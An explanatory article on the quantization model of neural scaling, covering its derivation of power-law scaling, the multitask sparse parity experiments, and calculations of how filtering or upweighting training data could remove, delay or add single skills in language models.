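# The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling and the Removal or Addition of Single Skills

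## The quantization hypothesis and how it explains scaling laws

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which a training procedure tunes on examples. Large language models are neural networks that learn to predict the next token of a text, where a token is a word or a fragment of one. In doing so they learn many abilities, such as adding numbers or closing the brackets in a line of code. It is an open question whether these abilities are separate pieces inside the network or only names that people give to parts of one continuous competence. If they are separate, a developer could leave one out, remove it afterwards or put it in early without changing the others. Otherwise, every such operation changes the whole network a little.

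The quantization model of neural scaling is a theory that a network's abilities come in separate pieces. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed it in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* to explain why networks improve so predictably as they grow. Training lowers the loss, which measures how far off the network's predictions are. For a language model, the loss on a token is large when the model gave that token a low probability. The studies reviewed in *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) found that, across many vision and language tasks, the loss on new data falls as a power law in the number of parameters, the amount of training data and the amount of computation. These relationships are called scaling laws. Under a power law of this kind, each doubling of, say, the parameters removes the same fraction of the loss remaining above a fixed floor.

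That smoothness seems to conflict with the results of testing one ability at a time. Larger models sometimes do things that smaller ones cannot do at all, and researchers call such abilities emergent. The quantization model is an attempt to explain how these sudden gains can produce a smooth curve.

### The three parts of the hypothesis

Michaud and colleagues state their conjecture, the quantization hypothesis, in three parts, which they label QH1 to QH3.

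- **QH1.** Many natural prediction problems break down into a countable set of skills, computations or pieces of knowledge that a network must acquire to lower its loss. These are the quanta (singular: quantum). A network has either learned a given quantum or not, and its performance depends only on which ones it has learned.
- **QH2.** Some quanta lower the loss more than others, and this puts them in a natural order, the Q Sequence. A well-trained network learns them in that order, so the effect of more scale is to get further down the list.
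- **QH3.** The frequencies with which the quanta help prediction follow a power law.

A quantum might retrieve a fact or carry out a small algorithm, such as continuing a numerical sequence. The name is an analogy with Max Planck's 1900 proposal that energy comes in discrete chunks. Michaud (2023) pointed out in a talk, also titled *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, that it is unrelated to the usual sense of "quantization" in machine learning, which means storing a network's numbers at low precision.

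The rank $k$ of a quantum is its place in the Q Sequence. Its use frequency $p_k$ is the share of training samples on which it helps prediction. The frontier $n$ is the rank of the last quantum a network has learned.

If networks always learn the quanta in order, as QH2 claims, then $n$ alone describes what a network can do. A small network trained on plenty of data and a large one trained on little data would have exactly the same skills if they had learned the same number of quanta. QH2 orders the quanta by how much they lower the loss, which can differ from the order of how often they are used unless every quantum lowers the loss by the same amount on the samples that use it. The basic version of the theory assumes this.

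### From use frequencies to a power law in the loss

Suppose a network has learned the first $n$ quanta and none after that. QH3 gives the use frequencies as

$$p_k = \frac{k^{-(\alpha+1)}}{\zeta(\alpha+1)}, \qquad \alpha > 0.$$

The denominator, the sum of $k^{-(\alpha+1)}$ over all ranks, makes the shares add up to one. The value of $\alpha$ determines how fast the frequencies fall with rank. It must be positive, because otherwise the sum over infinitely many ranks would be infinite.

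Now let the average loss on samples that use a quantum be $b$ while the network lacks it and $a$ once the network has it, with the same $a$ and $b$ for every quantum. The mean loss over all samples is

$$L_n = \sum_{k \le n} a\,p_k + \sum_{k > n} b\,p_k = a + (b-a)\sum_{k>n} p_k .$$

Every sample costs at least $a$, and a sample whose quantum lies beyond the frontier costs $b-a$ more. The gap between the current loss and the floor is therefore that extra cost times the share of samples that call for something the network has not learned. To find the share, replace the sum by an integral:

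$$\sum_{k>n} k^{-(\alpha+1)} \approx \int_n^\infty k^{-(\alpha+1)}\,dk = \frac{n^{-\alpha}}{\alpha}.$$

Putting this back in, and writing $L_\infty = a$ for the floor, gives

$$L_n - L_\infty \approx \frac{b-a}{\alpha\,\zeta(\alpha+1)}\; n^{-\alpha}.$$

So a power law in the frequencies with exponent $\alpha+1$ produces a power law in the loss with exponent $\alpha$. The exponent drops by one because the loss is a sum over the whole unlearned tail of the list.

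The formula with $\alpha = 0.4$ illustrates why the mean loss falls smoothly. The hundredth quantum helps on about one sample in 2,000. When a network learns it, the loss on those samples drops from $b$ to $a$, but the mean loss falls by only about a two-thousandth of that amount, which is too little to notice. Progress is also slow, since the network needs about 5.7 times as many quanta to halve the gap between the mean loss and $a$.

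The equal-benefit assumption has little effect on the shape of the curve. Michaud and colleagues also tried a starting loss of $-\log p_k$, the loss of a network that knows how common each answer is but ignores the context. With the loss after learning set to zero, the curve is the same power law plus a term with an extra factor of $\log n$, and it approaches a pure power law as $n$ grows. If learning instead multiplies the probability of the right answer by a constant, the power law is exact.

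### What sets the frontier

None of this mentions parameters or data yet. They come in through $n$, and Michaud and colleagues offer one simple mechanism for each resource.

If every quantum takes up the same capacity of $C$ parameters, a network with $N$ parameters has room for $n \approx N/C$ quanta, and the loss gap falls as $N^{-\alpha}$.

For data, assume that a network learns a quantum only if the training set holds at least $\tau$ samples that use it. This data threshold has a precedent in small algorithmic tasks, which networks master only when they see enough examples. A training set of $D$ samples contains about $D p_k$ that use quantum $k$, so the last quantum to make it in is the one for which

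$$D\,p_n = \tau, \qquad\text{hence}\qquad n \propto (D/\tau)^{1/(\alpha+1)}.$$

The loss gap then falls as $D^{-\alpha/(\alpha+1)}$. It falls more slowly with data than with parameters because each further quantum is rarer than the one before, so it takes more text to supply $\tau$ examples of it.

Training steps matter when a network sees each sample only once and the length of the run limits its performance. The number of steps needed to learn a quantum should be inversely proportional to its use frequency, since a rarer quantum contributes less to each update. If the first quantum takes $T$ steps, quantum $n$ takes $T n^{\alpha+1}$, counted from the start of the run. After $S$ steps the network has learned the first $n = (S/T)^{1/(\alpha+1)}$ quanta, and the scaling exponent is the same as for data. At $\alpha = 0.4$, halving the gap takes 5.7 times the parameters, or about 11 times the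 data or steps.

In this model, the tightest resource limit sets $n$, and adding more of any other resource has no effect. Michaud and colleagues list this as a weakness, because in practice larger networks also learn more efficiently from the same data. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests a weaker version of the idea on language models of 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters, trained with repeated passes over 100 to 400 million distinct tokens. The benefit of extra data grew with model size, as one would expect if small networks run out of capacity before they run out of examples. The standard Chinchilla formula instead predicts the same benefit at every model size, because it adds separate terms for parameters and data.

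Xu and colleagues then fitted a formula that Michaud had derived from the quanta picture,

$$L = E + \left(\frac{A}{N} + \frac{B}{U^{1/(1+\alpha)}}\right)^{\alpha},$$

where $U$ is the number of distinct tokens, $E$ is the floor and the bracket plays the part of $1/n$. It had one fitted constant fewer than Chinchilla and less than half the typical error (0.013 against 0.027, on losses of around 3.4). A variant with an extra constant, which controls how sharply the network passes from being short of parameters to being short of data, brought the error down to 0.008. This is decent support for the idea that the two resources act through a common bottleneck. It is weaker support for quanta as such, since the exponent was free in the fit and any theory with a shared bottleneck would lead to a similar formula.

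### Precursors, and why the power law has to be in the data

The data-scaling part of this argument predates the quantization model. Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, analysed a learner that only memorises, so it gets an item right if it has seen that item before and wrong otherwise. When the items follow a power law with exponent $\alpha+1$, the expected error falls as $D^{-\alpha/(\alpha+1)}$, the same exponent as above. Hutter's learner needs to see an item only once, while the quantization model requires $\tau$ sightings, and Michaud and colleagues note that a large threshold makes the learning curve less noisy. They also credit the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda and his co-authors with the earlier conjecture that sudden transitions in what a network can do may be ubiquitous in training.

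Hutter's analysis shows why the model needs QH3. If $m$ items are all equally common, the error falls exponentially, roughly as $e^{-D/m}$, rather than as the power law seen in practice. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) draws the same contrast for learning curves in general, and adds that neural network theory reached the same result independently, in Hutter's work and in the quantization model. If the frequencies fall exponentially with rank, the error does follow a power law, but it falls as $1/D$, far faster than in real networks. Discrete skills therefore produce the observed curves only if their frequencies have a long tail of the right heaviness. Word frequencies have a long tail, since in ordinary text a word's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank (Zipf's law). Whether skills follow the same pattern is a separate empirical question. Hutter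 called his model "totally unrealistic" as a description of deep learning, but maintained that it captures a true reason for scaling with data.

### Multitask sparse parity

To check that real networks can behave this way, Michaud and colleagues built multitask sparse parity, a problem whose quanta are known in advance. In a parity task, the network must determine whether certain bits in a string of zeros and ones add up to an even number (answer 0) or an odd number (answer 1). The task is sparse if only a few of the bits count, and the network has to find out which.

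The multitask version strings many of these together. Each input begins with control bits, exactly one of which is 1, and this bit tells the network which subtask it faces. The task bits follow. Take a small case with four control bits and eight task bits:

| | Bits |
|---|---|
| Control bits | 0 1 0 0 |
| Task bits | 0 1 1 0 1 0 1 0 |

The second control bit is on, so this is subtask 2. Suppose subtask 2 depends on task bits 2 and 7. Both are 1, so their sum is 2, which is even, and the answer is 0. If the first control bit were on instead, and subtask 1 depended on bits 3 and 8, the same task bits would give 1 + 0 = 1, and the answer would be 1. The network gets only inputs and answers, so it has to learn separately which bits matter for each subtask.

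The main experiment had 500 subtasks, each depending on 3 out of 100 task bits. Partial knowledge doesn't help with parity, because someone who knows only two of the three relevant bits can do no better than chance. The subtask frequencies followed a power law with $\alpha = 0.4$, so by the formula the most common subtask made up about a third of all samples and the rarest about one in 17,000.

The networks had a single hidden layer, 10 to 500 units wide. Michaud and colleagues measured scaling with data by fixing the width and varying the training set from 10,000 to 5 million samples, recording performance at the point in training where the test loss was lowest. They measured scaling with parameters by varying the width and drawing fresh samples throughout training. They also used a single run with fresh samples to measure how the loss fell with training steps.

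Mean loss fell smoothly, approximately as a power law, along all three axes, but the loss on each subtask stayed flat for a while and then dropped. The network solved a given subtask only above a rough threshold in network or training set size, and more frequent subtasks generally had lower thresholds. This pattern was less consistent when the width varied than when the amount of data did, possibly because the random initial parameters influence which subtasks a small network learns.

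Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026) found the same pattern on a similar task in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, where they trained a network on 64 parity tasks of two bits each. The network mostly learned more frequent tasks earlier (a rank correlation of −0.80 between frequency and time of learning), and the average loss took 22.6 times as long to fall as the loss on a typical single task.

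The parity experiment shows that gradient-based training, given data with the right structure, can produce a smooth power law out of hundreds of small jumps. It cannot show that language has that structure, because the experimenters built it in when they chose tasks that a network either solves or fails and set how often each one appeared. Minniti and colleagues make a similar point about their own results, and leave open whether complex skills, which may develop gradually, behave as parities do.

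### Predicted and measured exponents

Given $\alpha$, the theory predicts the exponent of the power law for each resource. In the toy problem $\alpha$ is known, so these predictions can be tested. The measured exponents do not always match them.

The prediction is most clearly wrong for training steps. For $\alpha = 0.4$ the predicted exponent is 0.29, but Michaud and colleagues measured about 0.45. Part of the reason is that rare subtasks took fewer steps to learn than expected, with learning time scaling as $p_k^{-0.81}$ rather than $p_k^{-1}$. Using 0.81 in the derivation raises the predicted exponent only to about 0.35, however, so there must be another cause. One possibility is that the derivation sums over infinitely many quanta, while the experiment has only 500. With 500 quanta, moving the frontier from rank 10 to rank 100 reduces the remaining loss about fourfold, compared with a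 factor of 2.5 for an infinite list. This effect is calculated from the formula and the experiment did not isolate it, but it would steepen every measured curve.

A short list of subtasks can't fully explain the mismatch either. For parameters, the measured exponent was higher than $\alpha$ when $\alpha$ was large and lower when $\alpha$ was small, and a short list would not lower it. Michaud and colleagues suspect that a network's size affects how well training works as well as how much the network can hold. For data, the exponents were well above the prediction at small $\alpha$. They attribute this to stopping each run at its lowest test loss, before the network had learned all the subtasks it was going to learn. When they also counted the subtasks learned later, the number grew with $D$ about as the threshold argument requires. This supports the part of the theory about which skills a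 dataset will teach, which matters more for adding or removing a skill than the exact slope of the loss does.

Minniti and colleagues got closer. Across three values of $\alpha$, their parameter exponents differed from the prediction by 1.4 to 5.7 per cent. Their data exponents were off by 10 to 27 per cent, and they had to leave out the flat stretches at the beginning and end of each curve, so the result depends somewhat on where they made the cuts. They also worked out that if the number of parameters a quantum needs grows with its rank as $k^{\delta}$, the parameter exponent becomes $\alpha/(1+\delta)$. One then can't infer the use frequencies from a measured scaling exponent alone, because a steep frequency curve with growing parameter needs can give the same exponent as a shallower curve with constant needs.

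Outside toy problems nobody knows $\alpha$ in advance, but the theory still relates two measurable exponents, $\alpha_N$ for parameters and $\alpha_D$ for data. It predicts that $\alpha_D = \alpha_N/(\alpha_N+1)$, so loss should always fall slightly more slowly with data than with parameters. Other theories predict that the two exponents are equal. Michaud and colleagues compared exponents published in earlier studies and found that many tended to support their relation, but judged the evidence too messy to settle the question.

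In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) present a competing theory. They state that no earlier theory could predict the exponents for any modern language model trained on natural text. Theirs derives the data exponent from how quickly the correlation between two tokens fades with the distance between them and how quickly the next token becomes more predictable as the context gets longer. It has no free parameters and matched the curves they measured on two text collections. Scaling laws are therefore poor evidence for quanta, because smooth power laws are compatible with discrete skills but can apparently also be derived without reference to skills. Evidence for discreteness has to come from studying individual skills.

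The basic derivation also makes two simplifications that probably don't hold for language. First, it assigns each sample to a single quantum (such samples are called monogenic), which allows the mean loss to be a sum over quanta weighted by $p_k$. Second, it treats the quanta as independent, so only a quantum's frequency determines when a network learns it. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) points out that the second simplification leaves the dependencies between skills largely unexplored. Multitask sparse parity satisfies the first by design, since only one control bit is on at a time, and comes close to satisfying the second because the experimenters picked each subtask's bits at random. A sentence that requires multiplying two long numbers violates both, because it calls for several skills at once and a network that cannot add will have trouble learning to multiply.

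## Removing or adding a skill when skills are independent

This section assumes that each skill is one quantum, that no quantum depends on another, and that a developer can change how often one quantum comes up in the training data without changing anything else. Under these assumptions, the equations that Michaud and colleagues published in 2023 determine what happens when a skill is missing or is learned early, though they did not work out these cases. Unless another source is cited, the formulas and figures below are new calculations from those equations, so they are predictions rather than findings. The examples use $\alpha = 0.4$, the value in the main parity experiment, and a network whose frontier is $n = 1{,}000$.

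### The cost of a missing quantum

Write $\Delta$ for $b - a$, the amount by which a quantum lowers the loss on each sample that uses it. Take a network that has learned the first $n$ quanta, and cut out quantum $k$. The loss rises by $\Delta$ on the samples that use this quantum and stays the same on all others. Those samples make up a share $p_k$ of the text, so the mean loss rises by

$$\Delta\,p_k .$$

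Removing the most common quantum raises the average loss by about a third of $\Delta$, removing the hundredth most common raises it by about a two-thousandth of $\Delta$, and removing the thousandth by about a fifty-thousandth. In every case, however, the loss on the samples that use the removed quantum returns to $b$.

This is the price of cutting a quantum out of a finished network. A network that never learns the quantum in the first place has $C$ parameters to spare, and the effect of that depends on which resource set the frontier. If it was capacity, the next quantum in line takes up the free space, and the net cost is

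$$\Delta\,(p_k - p_{n+1}).$$

Removing a skill close to the frontier barely raises the loss, since the network swaps one rare skill for another that is nearly as common. For the hundredth quantum, the replacement lowers the loss by only a twenty-fifth as much, so about 96 per cent of the increase remains. If data or training steps set the frontier, the network doesn't fill the freed space and the whole increase remains.

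Losing a fairly common skill, such as the hundredth quantum, is a small setback relative to the whole training run, because a slightly larger network could make up for it. Matching the value of that quantum takes about 25 quanta from beyond rank 1,000, which means a network about 2.5 per cent larger.

If a developer removes quantum $k$ from a trained network and then continues training it on ordinary text, the network should relearn $k$ before it learns anything new, because every other quantum it lacks is rarer than $k$.

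### Gaps that do not show in the total loss

Michaud went on in 2026 to calculate what happens if a network misses every $M$-th quantum for good, however large it grows. The result is that the scaling exponent does not change and only the floor of the loss rises. The algebra is short. The missing quanta have ranks $M, 2M, 3M$ and so on, and under the power law quantum $jM$ is less common than quantum $j$ by a factor of $M^{\alpha+1}$. All the missing quanta together therefore account for a share $M^{-(\alpha+1)}$ of the samples. If the network has otherwise got as far as rank $n$,

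$$L = a + \Delta\left[M^{-(\alpha+1)} + \left(1-\tfrac{1}{M}\right)\frac{n^{-\alpha}}{\alpha\,\zeta(\alpha+1)}\right].$$

The first term in the bracket is constant, and the second is the old power law with a slightly smaller coefficient. With $M = 10$, the network permanently lacks one skill in ten, but its loss still falls as $n^{-0.4}$, towards a floor that is higher by 4 per cent of $\Delta$.

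A researcher who saw only the loss curve would have trouble noticing that a network permanently lacked a skill. Even a perfect model can't fully predict text, and nobody has independently measured the lowest achievable loss, so researchers fit it as a constant. That constant would include the extra loss from the missing skill, and the text would look slightly harder to predict.

Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Olmo Hybrid*, extended the calculation to explain a difference between two network designs. They trained a 7-billion-parameter language model in which recurrent layers, which process text through a running memory, replaced three quarters of the usual attention layers. It reached the same loss on web text as a comparable standard model after training on 35 per cent fewer tokens. Their explanation supposes that each design can express only some tasks, and that a given task cannot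 be expressed with probability $\epsilon$. If the network cannot learn those tasks at all, the expected floor rises by $\epsilon\Delta$ and the exponents stay the same. For $\epsilon = 0.1$ the rise is 10 per cent of $\Delta$, compared with 4 per cent when the network misses every tenth quantum, because missing every tenth quantum leaves the nine most common ones in place, while random gaps may include them.

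In a milder variant, the network can learn the awkward tasks but needs more parameters or examples for each. A design that learns them with fewer parameters has more left over for unrelated tasks. Merrill and colleagues found the same exponents for both designs and no clear difference in the floors, so their measurements fit the milder variant better than permanent gaps. They suggest a controlled test with a known $\epsilon$ but leave it to future work.

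A single missing quantum is even harder to see than a missing tenth. It adds the constant $\Delta p_k$ to the loss at every scale. Even if $\Delta$ were 5 nats (the unit of loss with natural logarithms), losing the hundredth quantum would add only about 0.0026. If the developer also removes the skill's samples from the test set, the measured increase in loss is zero. Only testing a network on samples that use a skill can reliably show whether the network lacks it.

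### When a filter keeps a skill out

The calculation so far assumes that the skill is entirely absent, but filters on training data let some of the relevant text through. The retained fraction $f$ is the share of a skill's samples that is left after filtering, so a filter that catches 99 per cent of them has $f = 0.01$. A training set of $D$ samples then contains $f D p_k$ samples that use quantum $k$, and the network learns the quantum if this number reaches the data threshold $\tau$. For the quantum at the frontier, which nobody has filtered, $D p_n = \tau$. Putting the two together, the filter keeps the skill out only if

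$$f < \frac{p_n}{p_k} = \left(\frac{k}{n}\right)^{\alpha+1}.$$

The same condition applies if capacity sets the frontier. Filtering makes quantum $k$ as rare as the one that originally had rank $k f^{-1/(\alpha+1)}$, and the network has no room for it if that rank is greater than $n$. A filter that removes 99 per cent of a skill's samples multiplies its rank by about 27.

The table gives the highest retained fraction at which the filter still works, for skills at different depths.

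| Rank of the skill | $\alpha = 0.4$ | $\alpha = 0.083$ |
|---|---|---|
| $n/2$ | 38% | 47% |
| $n/10$ | 4.0% | 8.3% |
| $n/100$ | 0.16% | 0.68% |
| $n/1{,}000$ | 0.006% | 0.06% |

The right-hand column uses the exponent of 0.083 that Michaud and colleagues measured by comparing different sizes of Pythia, a family of open language models. In the theory, the parameter exponent equals $\alpha$, so this is a rough estimate of $\alpha$ for natural text. The estimate depends on the assumption that language model loss comes from quanta. With a lower $\alpha$, frequency falls more slowly with rank, which makes filtering easier for every skill in the table.

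A filter can miss more than a third of the relevant samples and still remove a skill halfway down the learned part of the list. For a skill whose rank is one hundredth of the frontier's, it must miss fewer than one sample in 600. This favours developers to some extent, because the abilities they most want to withhold are usually specialised and probably far down the list.

The formula also assumes that every quantum needs the same number of examples. If quantum $k$ needs $\tau_k$ examples, the condition becomes $f < \tau_k/(D p_k)$, so the filter can let through a larger fraction of the examples when a skill takes many examples to learn. The threshold isn't sharp in practice, since the parity networks learned their subtasks only roughly in order of frequency. A developer who wanted to be confident that a skill was absent would have to set $f$ well below the threshold.

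### How long the filter works

With the frontier written in terms of the data, the condition is $f < \tau/(D p_k)$. The right-hand side shrinks in proportion to $D$, so a filter that lets through any fixed share of the samples, however small, will fail once the training set is large enough. Without a filter the network learns quantum $k$ when the training set reaches $\tau/p_k$ samples. With one, it does so at $\tau/(f p_k)$. The filter has delayed the skill by a factor of

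$$\frac{1}{f}$$

in data, whatever the skill's rank and whatever the value of $\alpha$.

Suppose that $\tau$ is 1,000 and that one sample in 100,000 uses the skill. A network needs 100 million samples to learn the skill without a filter, and 10 billion with a filter that removes 99 per cent of the samples that use it. If a developer's training sets grow tenfold with each generation of models, this filter delays the skill by two generations. A three-generation delay would require a filter that lets through a tenth as many of these samples. To keep the skill out indefinitely, the developer must keep the number that get through below $\tau$, so the share that gets through must keep falling as the corpus grows.

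The delay is shorter when measured in model size. The number of parameters needed to reach a quantum is proportional to its rank, so the filter multiplies that number by $f^{-1/(\alpha+1)}$, which is 27 for the same 99 per cent filter.

The delay in training steps is the least certain of the three. The basic theory again gives $1/f$, but in the parity experiment learning time grew only as $p_k^{-0.81}$. If filtering out some of a skill's samples has the same effect as natural rarity, a 99 per cent filter slows learning by a factor of about 42 rather than 100. Both figures may be too high. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Physics of Skill Learning*, trained a small network on two independent parity tasks, one ten times rarer than the other. The rare task took about twice as long to learn, while the basic theory predicts ten times as long.

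They attribute this to the optimizer, the rule that turns the gradient (the direction in which the loss changes fastest) into parameter changes. To study this, they built a simplified system in which each skill is a separate direction in parameter space.

- With plain gradient descent, the time to learn the rare skill grew roughly as one over its frequency, as the quantization model assumes.
- With an optimizer that uses only the sign of each component of the gradient, the rare skill never took more than about twice as long as the common one. The common skill has the larger gradient and so determines nearly all the signs. Once the network has learned it, that gradient vanishes and the rare skill progresses at full speed.
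- Adam, a standard optimizer that resembles the sign-based one, gave results in between.

For filtering, this means that the delay in steps could be far smaller than $1/f$ if the network keeps receiving fresh text. It also means that skills can be independent as tasks and still affect each other in training, since the network would start on the rare skill sooner if the common one were absent. How far this carries over to thousands of skills is unclear. In the simplified system with more tasks, the clean one-after-another pattern held only for the first few skills and for steep frequency distributions. The data threshold is a separate limit, because an optimizer that learns quickly from rare examples still cannot learn a skill from a training set that contains too few of them.

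### Bringing a skill in early

Adding a skill works like filtering in reverse. Quantum $k$ lies beyond the frontier because the training set holds fewer than $\tau$ samples that use it. Multiplying those samples by a factor $u$ brings the skill up to the threshold when

$$u = \frac{p_n}{p_k} = \left(\frac{k}{n}\right)^{\alpha+1}.$$

To be learned, a skill twice as far down the list as the frontier needs 2.6 times its natural share of samples, one ten times as far needs 25 times, and one a hundred times as far needs about 630 times. At $\alpha = 0.083$ the last two figures drop to 12 and 147. Raising a skill's share by a factor $u$ lets the model learn it from $1/u$ as much training data, just as filtering its samples down to a fraction $f$ means it takes $1/f$ times as much.

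The factors are large, but they add little text because these skills are already so rare. The increase makes the skill exactly as common as the quantum at the frontier, which is used by about one sample in 49,000. This takes $\tau - D p_k$ extra samples, which is always less than $\tau$. If the developer keeps the training set at $D$ samples by dropping ordinary text at random, the frontier retreats by much less than one quantum, so the addition will usually displace no other skill.

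If capacity sets the frontier, the added skill displaces only quantum $n$, and the mean loss on ordinary text rises by $\Delta(p_n - p_k)$, which is at most a fifty-thousandth of $\Delta$. Adding a hundred skills from far beyond the frontier would displace the hundred rarest skills that the network would otherwise have learned, and would widen the gap between the loss and its floor by about 4 per cent.

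Copying the same examples may not be enough. In the version of the theory that Xu and colleagues use for training with repeated passes, $\tau$ counts tokens of distinct text, and further passes over that text add no new rare skills. When data is the limit, the developer therefore needs new examples, written by people or generated. When training steps are the limit, extra weight on the existing examples should be enough. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (Marosi and Antal, 2026) gives some evidence that weight and number are interchangeable. In chess models that read each game once, counting every reply to a check at a tenth of its normal weight had the same effect as keeping a tenth of the replies at full weight. The paper does not report results for weights above one.

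The same arithmetic implies, less believably, that most of the corpus is surplus. A network with a frontier of 1,000 needs $1{,}000\,\tau$ samples to learn all its skills, but its training set contains $\tau/p_n$ samples, about 49 times as many. The other 98 per cent are extra examples of common skills. A training set of the same size with equal numbers of examples for each quantum could teach a large enough network about 49,000 quanta. This follows only if examples beyond the first $\tau$ teach nothing and each example exercises a single skill. A sentence that uses a common skill is likely to use some rarer ones too, so cutting the surplus would also remove examples of rarer skills. The prediction that one rare skill can be added with few examples is much safer, because it requires only a tiny change to the corpus.

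### Forecasting when a skill will arrive

If when a network learns a skill depends on how often the skill is used, a developer who knew that frequency could predict when the skill will appear. Michaud and colleagues suggest this in their discussion of emergent abilities but do not try it. Following their equations, the developer would take a skill that a network has just learned as a reference and estimate how much rarer the skill in question is. A skill ten times rarer than the reference should need ten times as much data, whatever the value of $\alpha$. The required model size does depend on $\alpha$, because it depends on the skill's rank. At $\alpha = 0.4$, the skill also needs about 5.2 times as many parameters, and it appears once the network has enough of both.

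The hard part is estimating the frequency $p_k$, the share of samples on which the skill helps prediction. This is not the same as the share of documents about a subject. For example, counting pages on chemistry would not show how many of their tokens become easier to predict for a network that can balance an equation. If the estimate of $p_k$ is wrong by a factor of three, the forecast dataset size will be too.

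Differences in difficulty add to the error. Minniti and colleagues derive a learning time proportional to $\kappa/p$, where the conditional complexity $\kappa$ measures how hard the quantum is to learn given what the network already has. The reference skill should therefore be about as difficult as the skill being studied, but there is no established way to check this beforehand. Estimating the delay caused by a filter mostly avoids this error, because the filter changes $p$ but not $\kappa$, so difficulty cancels when one compares a skill with itself.

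That may be why forecasts of how much a skill will be delayed have worked better than any yet shown for when a skill will first appear. Marosi and Antal removed parts of the training signal for six skills in models of 60 million to 1 billion parameters trained on web text. From the results they predicted how much the same treatment would delay each skill in models of 7 billion parameters. They measured delay by how far the loss on all other text had to fall before the skill reached a set level, and their predictions were off by 0.058 nats on average. The method needs the large model's learning curve from unfiltered training, so it cannot predict when a new skill will first appear.

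Michaud and colleagues add that such a forecast gives a definite point at which an ability appears only if the ability depends on one quantum, or on several close together in the Q Sequence. An ability that depends on quanta scattered along the sequence would improve gradually.

### What the predictions depend on

Each formula above assumes that skills are discrete. If a network gets better at a skill gradually as it sees more examples, there is no threshold for $f$ to fall below, and a leaky filter leaves a weak version of the skill where the theory predicts none. The formulas also assume that each task uses one quantum. Removing a quantum that many tasks share would harm performance on all of them, and $\Delta p_k$ would then include much of the harm to tasks the developer meant to keep.

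Independence is needed so that removing one skill doesn't block others that build on it, and also so that the rest of the data doesn't teach the filtered skill. The chess experiments break this second requirement. Marosi and Antal found that they could predict a model's competence at answering checks if they replaced $f$ with an effective fraction,

$$f_{\text{eff}} = \frac{f+s}{1+s},$$

where $s$ is the contribution of all other training data relative to the skill's own examples. Early in training $s$ was about 0.15, so a model that had never trained on a reply to check behaved as if it had kept 13 per cent of them. Late in training $s$ had fallen to about 0.014. Even then, a filter with $f = 0.01$ would act like one that let through 2.4 per cent. If the same substitution holds for the time of arrival, the delay from this filter would be about 40-fold and not 100-fold.

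Finally, the filter must remove only its target. By these formulas, removing other text at random is fairly harmless. If a filter also removes 10 per cent of everything else, the frontier retreats by about 7 per cent and the gap between the loss and its floor widens by 3 per cent. Removing samples of closely related skills matters more, because each has its own threshold. If the filter removes half the samples of a neighbouring skill at rank $n/2$, the network still learns that skill, since it needs only 38 per cent of them. At rank $0.8n$ it would need 73 per cent, and the network loses it along with the target. Such precision is difficult when filtering whole documents. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports evidence that models can learn capabilities from short stretches of text inside documents, so a document filter has to discard a lot of harmless text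 to catch them.

Multitask sparse parity meets most of these conditions by construction, so it is the obvious place to test the predictions, and the experiment would take little compute. An experimenter could delete 90 per cent of the samples for the fiftieth most common of the original 500 subtasks, then train networks on datasets of increasing size. The network should then learn that subtask at about the dataset size at which it learns the 259th most common, and its results on the other 499 should barely change. None of the runs in the 2023 paper withheld a subtask, and no later published experiment seems to have done so. The closest is in *On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025), which removed the simple subtasks from a version of the problem in which a harder subtask combines them. Of 40 networks, 27 learned the harder subtask when the simple ones were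 in the data, and none did without them.

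## Evidence for and against discrete skills in language models

A data filter can keep a skill out completely only if a network either has that skill or lacks it. Multitask sparse parity meets this condition because partial knowledge of a subtask doesn't improve predictions. In text, a model does improve when it raises the probability of the right word from 10 to 20 per cent, so the task itself doesn't force it to learn a skill in one step. There is little evidence for or against language models learning skills that way, partly because the theory is compatible with almost any result.

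### Loss on single tokens

Michaud and colleagues looked for discrete skills in the Pythia models, which were trained on about 300 billion tokens of the Pile, a large and varied text collection. The models they used have 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters, not counting the tables that turn tokens into vectors and back. They ran the models on roughly 10 million tokens from the Pile's test set and recorded the loss on each token. For the six smallest models, the mean loss followed a power law with the exponent of 0.083 used earlier. The largest model did not fit this power law, and they left it out of the fit.

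In the basic theory a token's loss is either $b$ or $a$, so a plot of how often each loss occurs should have two peaks, but the Pythia plot doesn't. Losses near zero are by far the most common, and larger models have more of them, but they add almost nothing to the mean. Most of the mean comes from tokens with losses of 5 to 10 bits, where the model gave the right token a probability between one in 32 and one in 1,000. The plot rules out the simplest version of the theory for text, but not a version in which $a$ and $b$ vary between quanta, which would spread out the two peaks.

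Michaud and colleagues then tracked the loss on individual tokens across model sizes. On some tokens, the loss drops at one size, as expected if the token is monogenic, meaning that predicting it depends on a single quantum. More often, the loss drops at several sizes, which they interpret as a sign that the token is polygenic and depends on several quanta, so removing one would make the prediction only partly worse. They describe monogenic and polygenic tokens as two ends of a spectrum.

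Even a sharp drop on the plot could reflect gradual improvement, because the seven models span a 340-fold range of sizes and neighbouring sizes differ by a factor of about 2.6 on average. The smooth curves are ambiguous too, since predictions of a token should improve smoothly whether they benefit from many quanta or depend on a skill that the network learns bit by bit. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that their two labels presuppose quanta, and that it might be simpler to treat scaling as a smooth process.

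### Grouping tokens by their gradients

If quanta exist, it should be possible to list them. Michaud and colleagues tried to do this with Quanta Discovery from Gradients, which uses the gradient of the loss on each token. This gradient indicates how each parameter affects the prediction, so two predictions that rely on the same part of the network should have similar gradients.

1. Pick 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicts with a loss below 0.1 nats, which means that it gives the right token a probability above 90 per cent. Leave out tokens that it could get by copying a three-token sequence from earlier in the text, since these are very common and the method had trouble grouping them.
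2. For each token, compute the gradient for the parameters in the attention and feed-forward layers, string it out into one long vector and scale that vector to length one.
3. Measure the angle between every pair of vectors and convert it into a similarity between 0 and 1.
4. Apply spectral clustering, a standard algorithm that treats the similarities as links in a network and cuts it into groups with strong links inside and weak links between them. The experimenter chooses the number of groups, and the main examples come from a run with 400.

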